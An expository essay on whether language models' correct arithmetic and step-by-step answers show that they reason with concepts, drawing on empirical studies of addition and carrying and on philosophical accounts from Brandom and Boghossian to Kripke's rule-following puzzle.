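# Do Correct Multi-Step Answers Show That Language Models Reason with the Concepts They Use?

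## What does a run of correct answers leave undecided?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and solve problems. Such models now complete long calculations and proofs correctly, and in their working they use words such as "add," "therefore" and "every" much as a person would. Some philosophers and computer scientists take this success as evidence that a model has the concepts those words express and reasons with them. Others think a network can produce the right words and digits without having any concepts.

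A model can add whole numbers reliably up to a certain length and fail on slightly longer ones, even though the rules of addition are the same for both. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave a small open model called Lucie-7B extra training on sums of up to thirty digits. It then got 98.6 percent of new sums in that range exactly right, but only 13.6 percent of sums with thirty-one or thirty-two digits and 2.3 percent of sums with thirty-three or thirty-four.

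Larger models lose accuracy more slowly as the numbers get longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 a hundred sums at every length from one digit to a hundred and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy still fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did the sum with a short program. Models of that generation had already won medals at international mathematics competitions.

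One reading of such a record is that the model has the same concept of addition as people but slips on long sums. Someone adding two forty-digit numbers by hand may well drop a carry, and no one concludes that they meant something else by "plus." On this shared-concept reading, the model's wrong answers are mistakes because addition is the standard for judging them.

On a different-concept reading, the model makes no mistake, because it correctly computes another function that matches addition up to thirty digits and differs from it after that. The function in Saul Kripke's famous puzzle about addition is deliberately contrived, but researchers have found procedures in real networks that nearly match addition. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied small open models adding three-digit numbers. A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, so it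 has to predict whether a carry will arrive from the right. The models that write one digit at a time behaved as if they checked only the next column. Under this rule, a model predicts a carry if the two digits there add up to ten or more, predicts none if they add up to eight or less, and chooses at random if they add up to nine. For 147 + 293, the next column is 4 + 9, so the rule predicts a carry and gives the right first digit. For 147 + 255, the next column is 4 + 5, and whether it produces a carry depends on 7 + 5, one column further along. The rule doesn't use that column, so half the time the answer would start with a 3 instead of a 4.

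Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using this rule should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the 97.1 percent they measured for one of the models they tested, Gemma-7B, when it saw no worked example. But they treat the nineteen possible column totals as equally common. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to nine, which lowers the prediction to about 95 percent and makes the fit looser than it looks. The errors cluster in the columns where a model using the rule would have to guess, which is better evidence for the rule than the overall score.

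Alternatively, the model may have no arithmetical concept. It may have learned many regularities about which digits tend to follow which, enough to produce the right digits for sums like those in its training but not for sums beyond thirty digits. On this reading, the long answers are wrong by our standards, but the model didn't break a rule, because it wasn't following ours or any other.

All three readings fit every correct answer up to thirty digits. They also fit the wrong answers beyond that length, at least if we only count them.

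### How a model comes to write a sum

Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. The number 147 is one token for Meta's Llama 3 and three for Mistral-7B. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

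*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, an algorithm works through a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and keeps adjusting the network's internal weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody programs in a rule for adding, but sums occur in the text, and a network predicts that text better if it gives a high probability to 402 after "147 + 255 =". Posttraining then uses curated examples of good replies and human rankings of the model's output to turn this text predictor into something that answers questions. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a model cannot have concepts because it only predicts tokens. The objective that shaped a network does not fully describe what the network does, and a network could predict sums well by adding.

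The most capable models go through a further stage of posttraining that teaches them to write out intermediate steps, called the trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. For 147 + 255, a trace might be: 7 plus 5 is 12, write 2 and carry 1; 4 plus 5 plus 1 is 10, write 0 and carry 1; 1 plus 2 plus 1 is 4; the answer is 402. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that prominent published recipes for this stage mainly reward the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for a correct answer in the right format and did not score the content of the steps. Such training reinforces a step that helps the model reach 402, whether or not the step is true.

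Writing out steps helps a language model partly because the model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another. If it has to follow a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups, for example, each instruction acts on the result of the one before, and a long enough list requires more successive operations than the layers allow. If the model writes down where the cups are after each instruction, it can read that note on its next run and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in transformers, the network design behind most language models. It proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can compute. Without the steps, it is limited to a much narrower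 class of problems. In the paper's experiments, networks with few layers learned to track rearrangements like those of the cups when they could write steps. Without steps, networks needed a great many layers or failed.

Addition is easier than the cups. Bie and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle add exactly in a single pass, so the failures on long sums do not come from a hard limit of the design. Training does not reliably produce the exact solution, and writing out the steps makes a good one easier to learn. *Show Your Work* (2021) gave an early demonstration with models trained on sums of one to eight digits. Models that learned to give only the answer failed completely on nine and ten digits, while among those that learned to write out the long addition, larger models did better on these longer sums.

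### Four claims about one answer

A reader who sees a model work through 147 + 255 step by step and reach 402 may draw four conclusions, each of which requires different evidence: the answer is correct, the steps are valid, the steps show how the model got the answer, and the model understands addition.

A calculator can check whether the answer is correct, but a reader has to check each line to tell whether the trace is valid, meaning that its steps derive the answer from the problem. Changing "7 plus 5 is 12" to "7 plus 5 is 13" and nothing else makes the trace invalid but leaves the answer correct. Models do produce correct answers with invalid traces. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out the state of the calculation after every column. On a hundred five-digit sums, the open model Qwen3-32B got 90 right, but only 24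 of those 90 came with the sequence of states that the rule produces.

A valid trace can still be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. A pupil can copy 402 from the back of the book and then write out faultless working that played no part in getting the answer. A model could do something similar, at least on short problems. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on the argument that a sufficiently long chain of dependent operations has to pass through the written text, because the model has a limited number of layers. A three-digit sum needs a far shorter chain, so the model doesn't have to use what it writes.

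To find out whether a model uses the steps it writes, researchers have to compare its answers with and without them, or change the steps and see whether the answers change. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested one small model, Olmo-3, at three successive points in its post-training, on sums of two, four and six digits. Writing steps gave a statistically significant gain over giving the answer alone only at the last point, where the gain was 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then fed the traces from each version to the others. Traces from the last version raised accuracy for all three, so the content of the text contributed to the answers. This doesn't show that the steps help because of what they appear to mean. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that solved complex problems after producing only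 rows of dots, apparently because every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers.

An invalid trace doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning with the concepts, either. Puduppully and colleagues caution that the model may have done useful reasoning internally that its written steps don't accurately reflect.

A run of correct answers also leaves undecided whether a model understands what it is doing. A pocket calculator gives the correct answer, 402, but nobody credits it with the concept of addition. A child can carry out the column method perfectly without knowing why the 1 moves to the left. An accountant who understands addition will still sometimes get a sum wrong. Cognitive scientists explain such mistakes by separating competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion, when tiredness or distraction may interfere. Millière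 and Buckner apply this distinction to models, which may fail at something they are able to do or succeed for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Long familiarity with people helps us guess when their answers reflect their ability. It may help less with models, if the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) is right that their pattern of success and failure is unlike that of any natural intelligence.

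### Sums nobody has tried

The point at which models fail keeps moving. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 multiplications correctly in the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. It would be a mistake to base an argument on the claim that models cannot do arithmetic. But every test covers a limited range of problems, and people who rely on a model will eventually give it one outside that range. What they should expect depends on whether the model's correct answers came from reasoning with the concepts it uses.

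If the model adds and sometimes slips, errors should become gradually more common as the chances for error increase. Bie and colleagues use a simple version of this idea, in which the model errs independently, with probability p, on each column whose total is right at the border between carrying and not carrying. A sum with n such columns then comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are of this kind, so with p at 1 percent a model would get about 96 percent of twenty-digit sums right and about 82 percent of hundred-digit sums. For several models, the position of the first carrying error fits this account well.

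Lucie-7B's errors do not fit a constant rate of slips. A rate low enough to leave 98.6 percent of sums correct up to thirty digits would leave about 97 percent correct at thirty-two, but the model got 13.6 percent right. A defender of the shared concept can reply that the model adds correctly but has trouble reading such long numbers, since its extra training included none. Barman and colleagues concede that their test does not fully separate reading errors from adding errors.

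If the model computes some other function, its errors should be predictable from that function and should appear in short sums as well as long ones. For example, a model that checks only the next column for a carry has to guess at 147 + 255, where the middle digits add up to nine. It never fails at 11 + 19, where the last digits add up to ten and a carry is certain. A model that adds but sometimes slips near the border between carrying and not carrying could get either sum wrong. Bie and colleagues count errors on both kinds of sum together, so their totals can't be used to distinguish these two models, though separate counts could.

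If the model relies only on a stock of patterns, changes that make no difference to the arithmetic should greatly affect its accuracy, and some do. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, and it adds more accurately when the number of digits is a multiple of three. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) reports a larger effect from replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols. Models that got over 99 percent of ordinary sums right, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell to scores as low as 7.5 percent. A person learning ten new symbols would also slow down and make errors, so some decline is compatible with having the concept, but a fall of that size is much harder to explain as slips.

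A model's errors are often consistent both with its using a concept and with its not using it. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, gave more than a hundred model variants rows of identical symbols to count. The models counted exactly up to some limit and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, which looks like guessing. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a different pattern in Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit. A procedure that is not quite counting could produce such regular errors. But the model typically writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it may lose a hundred along the way, as a person might.

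## What does it take to reason with a concept?

A missing hundred is a slip in counting only if the model was counting, and philosophers disagree about what counting requires. On the most demanding accounts, people who reason with a concept must be accountable for their claims, or at least see why their premises support their conclusion. The least demanding accounts require only that they deal flexibly with new cases. So two philosophers could agree about everything a model did when it wrote 402 after "147 + 255 =" and still disagree about whether it reasoned.

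### Answering for what one says

A parrot can learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Brandom compares the parrot to a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. Both classify things by responding to them differently, and the parrot may do so as reliably as a person. But the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green," following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's colored." Following Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom holds that having a concept consists in practical mastery of such connections. On this view, nobody can have just one concept, because part of grasping "red" is knowing how it relates to "green" and "colored."

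A parrot that says "402" on hearing "147 plus 255" need not understand the sum. Someone who understands it also knows that 402 minus 255 is 147, that the total can't also be 392, and that a farmer with 147 sheep who buys 255 more needs room for 402. They don't have to be able to state any rules. In Brandom's example, anyone who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. This inference is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and accepting it is part of understanding those words, regardless of any skill in logic. On this account, a long run of correct sums is weak evidence of understanding, and correct answers to connected questions are much stronger evidence. Current language models usually get those questions right too.

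The account is also social. For Brandom, applying a concept means committing oneself to a claim, which is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Such a claim can "both serve as and stand in need of reasons" (Brandom, 2018). If I say that the total is 402 and a colleague gets 392, I owe an explanation, and one of us has to withdraw a claim.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this theory to language models and look for the norms in the human rankings that guide posttraining. They add that because the theory starts from the norms of a public language, it lets them stay neutral about whether the model has a mind. But a trainer can also shape a parrot's calls by rewarding the ones people like, so the rewards alone don't turn a response into a commitment. What a model does after making a claim would be better evidence. Suppose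 it has said that 402 is odd and someone points out that 402 is twice 201. A speaker who is committed to the claim should withdraw it, along with anything inferred from it. If the model withdrew claims just as readily when the user's objection was wrong, it would be responding to approval and not to reasons.

### Seeing that the conclusion follows

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what turns a sequence of thoughts into an inference. Suppose I remember that it rained last night, know that if it rained the streets are wet, and conclude that the streets are wet. My first two thoughts have to cause the third, but Boghossian argues that this isn't enough. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world" without the person inferring the second from the first. On his view, this isn't an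 inference because the person doesn't take the first thought to support the second. His Taking Condition requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

One of Boghossian's arguments for the condition bears on machines. Suppose someone claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between and no knowledge of Andrew Wiles's proof. The step could never lead from truth to falsehood, but it hardly seems possible for an ordinary person to infer the theorem this way. Boghossian argues that this is because no ordinary person can see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof. If he is right, a step can be perfectly reliable without being an inference. By the same reasoning, a model that produced the sum of two thirty-digit numbers in a single pass would not have inferred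 it, unless something in the network played the role of seeing why the sum is right.

The classic objection comes from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In terms of the rain example, a tortoise accepts that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, but won't accept that the streets are wet. Achilles asks it to grant that if both of those statements are true, the streets are wet. The tortoise grants this and still won't draw the conclusion. It now wants a fourth premise, that the first three together support the conclusion, and the same demand applies to each premise it adds. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, this belief looks like one more premise, and nobody could ever finish an inference.

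A defender can reply that the belief stays in the background and never joins the premises. Boghossian finds this unhelpful because a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion rests on it, and the original question was what it is for a conclusion to rest on something. He finds it more natural to say that the thinker follows a rule, such as modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q." But if following a rule involves grasping what it says and working out what it requires in the case at hand, every use of the rule needs a further inference and the regress starts again. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions*, he ends up treating rule-following as a basic relation that nothing else can explain. That stops the regress, but it leaves us with no idea what to look for in a network or a brain.

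Other philosophers would drop the condition, as Wright (2012) recommends in a reply to Boghossian's paper. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. In a later paper, Boghossian grants that a quick inference like the one about the rain seems to involve no state of taking, although an adult could think the further thought. He had used that example to introduce the condition, so his concession makes it harder to disqualify a model just because no such state is apparent.

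If the condition does hold, neither a model's answers nor its explanations settle whether it reasoned with a concept. Boghossian objects to the idea that my reasons are whatever I would cite if asked. Citing a reason may be very good evidence that I acted on it, he argues, but can't make it true that I did, because the reason has to have helped cause my conclusion. A model can cite the carried 1 when a user asks why the total is 402, whether or not the carried 1 helped cause that answer. Millière and Buckner point to a more basic obstacle. Accounts of this kind often define reasoning as a change in beliefs or intentions, and philosophers dispute whether language models have any. If they have none, they cannot reason in this sense, however good their proofs are.

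### Rules that work whatever the subject

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want an account that fits what psychologists have found, including inferences people make without noticing. In one experiment they cite, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p flashed up for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the participants had just read both. A mere link between the two ideas should have worked in both directions, but the effect followed modus ponens and not the invalid argument from q to p.

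Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic unit of reasoning a bare inferential transition, a step from one thought to another. Both thoughts must have a sentence-like structure, made of parts that can recur in other thoughts. A rule in the system's architecture must lead from the structure of the first to the structure of the second, with no other factor responsible for the step. The architecture contains a rule if, other things being equal, the system produces a thought that fits the rule's "then" part whenever it has one that fits the "if" part. The system never has to consult a statement of the rule. This stops the regress in Lewis Carroll's tortoise story, because modus ponens is the way the thinker gets from some beliefs to others rather than a further belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that having such a rule is already an implicit form of taking the premises to support the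 conclusion.

The rule also has to be a logical one. An engineer could build a system that always goes from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet." They don't count this as inference, because the rule it follows is useless for anything except rain and streets. Modus ponens works for any subject. Boghossian gives this example: if x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then x has no Cauchy surface; x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time; so x has no Cauchy surface. A reader can be confident of this inference while knowing almost nothing about either term.

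Shea, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes more generally between computations tied to particular contents and computations that work for any content. A network that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has learned something about those words only. In Shea's view, human conceptual reasoning uses both kinds, as in column addition. A schoolchild remembers 7 + 5 = 12 as a fact about those two digits, then carries the 1 by a procedure that is the same for all digits. Finding memorized digit facts inside a model would therefore not rule out that it was adding. That would depend on whether it combines those facts by a general procedure.

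On this account, the step from "Apples are red" to "Apples are colored" is an inference only if the thinker also thinks that red things are colored. Otherwise it is an association. Brandom sides with Sellars, who rejected the assumption that every such step contains an unstated "if." One view Sellars rejected treats these steps as "activated associations which mimic inference, concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores.'" The dispute matters for language models because much of what they learn from text is which claims go together. Brandom could count a model's move from "scarlet" to "red" as mastery of a concept, while his opponents could count it as an association.

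Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a way to tell inferences from associations. Inferences respond to evidence, while associations weaken only when the two things repeatedly appear apart. A person who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. One could test a model this way by stating in the prompt that all bananas in some country are red. If the model infers, that one sentence should be enough to change its answers about bananas there. The word "red" in the prompt might produce the right answer by association, so a less direct question would be better, such as whether a banana there would be easy to spot in a bowl of lemons.

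A score on ordinary problems can mislead about whether a mind has a rule of inference. A mind with modus ponens in its architecture may seldom reason in line with it because something keeps interfering, while a mind without the rule may match it by association. The account would be untestable if any failure could count as interference, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum restrict the term to disruption by another system or by a cause below the level of thought, such as a blow to the head. Lucie-7B, for example, added well up to thirty digits but failed just beyond that, and two explanations would fit the same score. If one part of the network garbles a long number before the part that adds can use it, the model has the rule for addition but fails to apply it. If nothing interferes and the procedure stops working, the model never had the rule.

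It is also unclear whether a neural network can have thoughts with the right kind of structure. Networks can learn circuits that work for any content, but Millière and Buckner consider it an open question whether a network's internal states are sentence-like enough to count as such thoughts.

### How little could be enough?

Cameron Buckner has proposed a much lower bar, designed to include animals that have no language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, practical inference can work by similarity over something like a map or model of a situation, guided by rules of thumb suited to the environment. An animal that avoids a strange berry because it resembles one that made it ill might qualify. A person who judges that 147 + 255 must be about 400 because it is close to 150 + 250 might also qualify. A language model would pass if general procedures, sensitive to the structure of its internal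 states, guided its steps, but not if it only reproduced memorized question-answer pairs.

Correct answers count for more on this account than on the others. There are roughly 10⁶⁰ pairs of thirty-digit numbers, so Lucie-7B can't have memorized the totals it got right, and something in the network must generalize. But a model that checked only the next column for a carry could also meet Buckner's standard, because its rule applies to any digits even though it isn't addition. So even if a system reasons by that standard, it may be unclear which concept it is reasoning with.

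### What makes it the concept of addition?

Inferential role theories, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, identify a concept by what supports applying it and what follows from applying it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or sell them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use a chemical scent. All of these would be stamps because of how they relate to paying, letters and delivery. Similarly, the symbol AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE as it should.

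Piantadosi and Hill conclude that what a model means depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we can't determine it from the training data or the training objective. They think a model could learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Much of their evidence about internal states is indirect, since it consists of models doing well on tasks that require knowing how concepts are related. They also cite studies that examined internal states directly and found, for example, that models place words along scales such as small to big.

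Millière and Buckner raise two doubts. The statistical connections a model learns may only simulate inferential roles, and in Block's version concepts also have to link perception with action, which a text-only model cannot do in any straightforward way. The second doubt is more serious for "red" than for "plus" or "and," which depend much less on the senses. The core of their roles can even be stated exactly. "P and q" follows from p together with q, and each of them follows from it. For whole numbers from zero up, two equations fix addition completely:

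a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The first equation means that adding zero changes nothing, and the second means that raising b by one raises the total by one. Any function that matches addition for numbers of up to thirty digits but differs from it for longer ones must violate one of these equations for some numbers.

But people who use "plus" also make inferences that go beyond the two equations. An accountant infers the tax due from a total. A child may infer that adding always makes a number bigger, which is false for zero and for negative numbers. If every inference a person makes with a concept is part of that concept, the accountant and the child have different concepts of addition. So do two accountants, if one of them thinks 402 is an unlucky total. This is the problem of holism. Every new belief might change all of a person's concepts, and mistakes become hard to explain, since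 a person who infers 392 from 147 + 255 would just have a concept for which the inference is correct. Models would not share our concepts, but people would not share concepts with each other either.

One way out is to count only core inferences, such as the two equations. This works well for addition but badly for postage stamps, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether there is a sharp line between inferences that belong to a concept and those that merely reflect what people believe. Another is to treat the similarity of roles as a matter of degree. Piantadosi and Hill lean this way, since "water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered H₂O, and the discovery made it richer. But similarity does not settle which standard of correctness applies. A function that matches addition up to thirty digits has a role very similar to addition's, yet its answer to a forty-digit sum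 can be correct for that function but wrong for addition.

### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

Social externalism, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, avoids the problem by making a person's concepts depend partly on facts outside that person. Burge imagined a patient who suspects that arthritis has spread to his thigh, not knowing that it affects only joints. The patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other disease, because he uses the public word and would accept a doctor's correction. He and the doctor can share the concept even though they draw different inferences with it.

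A chatbot might come to share our concepts in the same way. Suppose one gives medical advice but has never had a headache. It uses the word "headache" as its users do, relies on what they tell it to judge whether they have one, and changes its usage when someone corrects it. If that is enough to give Burge's patient the doctor's concept of arthritis, it should be enough to give the chatbot our concept of a headache.

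The argument needs two further conditions. First, the chatbot has to represent headaches, not just the word "headache". On one influential view, whether it does depends on what the system is for. A program for advising patients has to track their symptoms, while one that exists only to continue text only needs to track words. Second, the chatbot's representations must recombine, so that if it can represent red skin and a green plant, it can also represent green skin and a red plant. An early model such as GPT-3, trained only to predict text, would fail the first condition, but later training may have changed that. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences selects internal states partly because they help the model get facts right, which would give those states the function of representing the world.

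For addition, this argument supports the shared-concept reading over the different-concept reading. If a model uses "plus" as a word of English, then addition is the standard for whether its forty-digit sums are correct, whatever procedure it runs. But the argument can't rule out that the model has no concept, because it takes for granted that the system has concepts and addresses only which ones. The parrot also got the word "red" from English speakers, without getting the concept. Sharing a concept also doesn't guarantee any skill with it, as the patient with the sore thigh illustrates. The best evidence would come from correcting the model. For example, someone could show it that it had dropped a carry, then check whether it changed only that line or also handled later sums differently.

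### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding by the connections a network makes internally, and think a yes-or-no question is the wrong one to ask. At the conceptual level, the network connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic of conversation. Brandom could object that a parrot's brain presumably contains a state that responds to red things and makes it say "red" without giving it the concept. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that they also require such patterns to connect with one another, as "cat" does with "mammal." This requirement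 brings their view closer to Brandom's than their starting point suggests.

The next level is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting such concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeping track as the facts change. The highest level is grasping the principle behind many facts. The main example is a small network that learned to add around a circle of 113 numbers, the way hours add on a clock, so that 55 + 71 comes to 13. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that it had stopped relying on memorized answers and was treating the numbers as rotations of a circle. Its answers on the training examples were just as correct before the change as after it, so no one could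 have told from them which method it was using.

Large models are usually less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digit to get 95. Some critics deny that such a mixture amounts to understanding, because they think understanding means explaining a lot with a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need a few principles because they can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a network can. Their reply is convincing only where the rules of thumb together cover every case. The column method works for numbers of any length, but a collection of tricks that works for short sums may fail on long ones, and then a general principle is useful even to a network that can store thousands of rules.

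A high score on familiar problems is not decisive on any of these accounts, and each requires something further:

| Account | What it requires | Evidence that would bear on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and reasons | Mastering a concept's connections and answering for one's claims | Whether the model draws the connected conclusions and withdraws claims for good reasons but not under mere pressure |
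| Taking Condition | Drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it | Whether the model has beliefs, and whether the reasons it cites caused its answer |
| Bare inferential transitions | A logical rule in the architecture that acts on sentence-like thoughts | Success with unfamiliar contents, and causes of error that lie outside the rule |
| Computation for any content | A procedure that stays the same whatever it is about | Whether one internal procedure handles all digits or subjects |
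| Minimal inference | Flexible, general responses, possibly based on similarity | Success on problems too numerous to memorize |
| Inferential role | The right relations among concepts | How the model's internal states affect one another, and whether its answers respect core inferences |
| Social externalism | Having concepts and using public words with deference to other speakers | Whether the model can recombine what it represents, and how it responds to correction |
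| Three levels of understanding | Internal connections between appearances, facts or principles | Changes to internal states that alter the answers in the expected way |

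## Can any number of correct answers show which rule a model follows?

Two functions can agree on every sum anyone has ever worked out and still differ on the next one. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the philosopher Saul Kripke used this fact to ask what makes it true that a person who says "plus" means addition. He took the puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules and illustrated it with one easy sum.

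Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks him for 68 + 57. He answers 125. A skeptic then says that if Jones wants to go on using "plus" as he did before, he should answer 5, because all along he meant a different function by it. Kripke calls this function "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's earlier sums used numbers below 57, so they fit quus and addition equally well. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he argues that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and it is surprisingly hard to say which. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has some largest number they have added, and the skeptic can define quus to differ from addition just above that number.

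The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic grants Jones a perfect memory and full access to everything in his mind and past behavior that could bear on the question. If he still can't find a fact that settles what he meant, she concludes that there is none. The doubt also applies to what Jones means today, since whatever fails to settle what he meant last year fails to settle that too.

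Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reduces the argument to two premises: no facts about Jones determine that he means addition rather than quus, and if no facts determine this, it isn't true that he means addition. Most replies try to name such a fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts at least ten candidates that Kripke's skeptic considers. One is that Jones has a general instruction in mind: to add x and y, count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. But Jones has counted only finitely many heaps, so the skeptic can ask what he meant by "count." The same problem arises for the column method, and for a language model given the rules of addition in its prompt. The model still has to apply the words in those rules, and it has applied them only finitely many times.

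### What a speaker would answer

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, Jones might mean addition because he would give the sum if someone asked him, even for numbers he has never come across.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so the skeptic can propose a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass on Earth has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. Boghossian answers that the glass could have the same physical makeup on Alpha Centauri as it has here, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. We can learn little about Jones as he is now from what he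 would do with such a brain.

Systematic mistakes cause more trouble for the view that a person's dispositions fix what he means. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but on this view he means a function for which 28 is the right answer. A defender can try to count only the answers Smith gives in normal conditions, when he is sober, rested and clearheaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jared Warren's version of this reply and gives a reason to doubt that it works. Someone who gives the sum in normal conditions could still mean a function like quus and be answering incorrectly by its standard. To exclude that, the definition of "normal" would apparently have to include that the person means addition.

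Kripke's main objection is that a disposition is a fact about what Jones will say, whereas the fact that he means addition determines what he should say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning carries such an "ought". The problem about Smith arises either way, because it requires only that some answers be right and others wrong.

A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to study, because anyone who has the weights can measure exactly how probable the model makes each continuation of a text. But these measurements don't show which answers are mistakes. Lucie-7B's dispositions include the wrong totals it gives for thirty-one-digit sums, and if its dispositions fix what it means by "+", those totals are correct. Barman and colleagues add that a training objective resembles a disposition because it assigns probabilities to types of context, including new ones. The skeptic will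 ask what justifies assuming that contexts outside the training range follow the same pattern as those inside it.

Kripke also made this point about machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument from a 1984 lecture. Whether a device is malfunctioning depends on which program we take it to be running, so we can't establish that it multiplies by saying it would output the product if it didn't malfunction. Burgess imagines "nultiplication," which gives the product of any two numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If a device outputs zero for numbers above the limit, physically examining it can't show whether it is a broken multiplier or a working nultiplier.

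The designers' intentions settle which rule an ordinary machine follows. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, mention the early Pentium processors, which divided certain numbers wrongly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed the fault when his program for generating primes produced errors. It counted as a bug because the manufacturer had built the chip to divide. The human brain has no known designer whose intentions could settle which rule it follows.

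Like a chip, a language model has developers who want it to answer sums correctly, so a wrong total is a fault in the product. But as with a brain, nobody wrote the procedure that produces the total. We can judge the answer by what the developers intended, but their intentions don't settle whether the network ran an adding procedure that failed or a different procedure that worked as usual. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, maintains that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a small addition to avoid Kripke's objection. If he is right, there can be a fact about which function a network computes, though people would still have to find it.

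### Going on in the same way

Quus has an arbitrary break that addition lacks, so the simplest hypothesis is that Jones adds. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the skeptic denies that there is any fact for them to be about. Kripke and Crispin Wright also point out that Jones knows directly that 125 fits what he meant, without having to infer the best explanation of his old sums.

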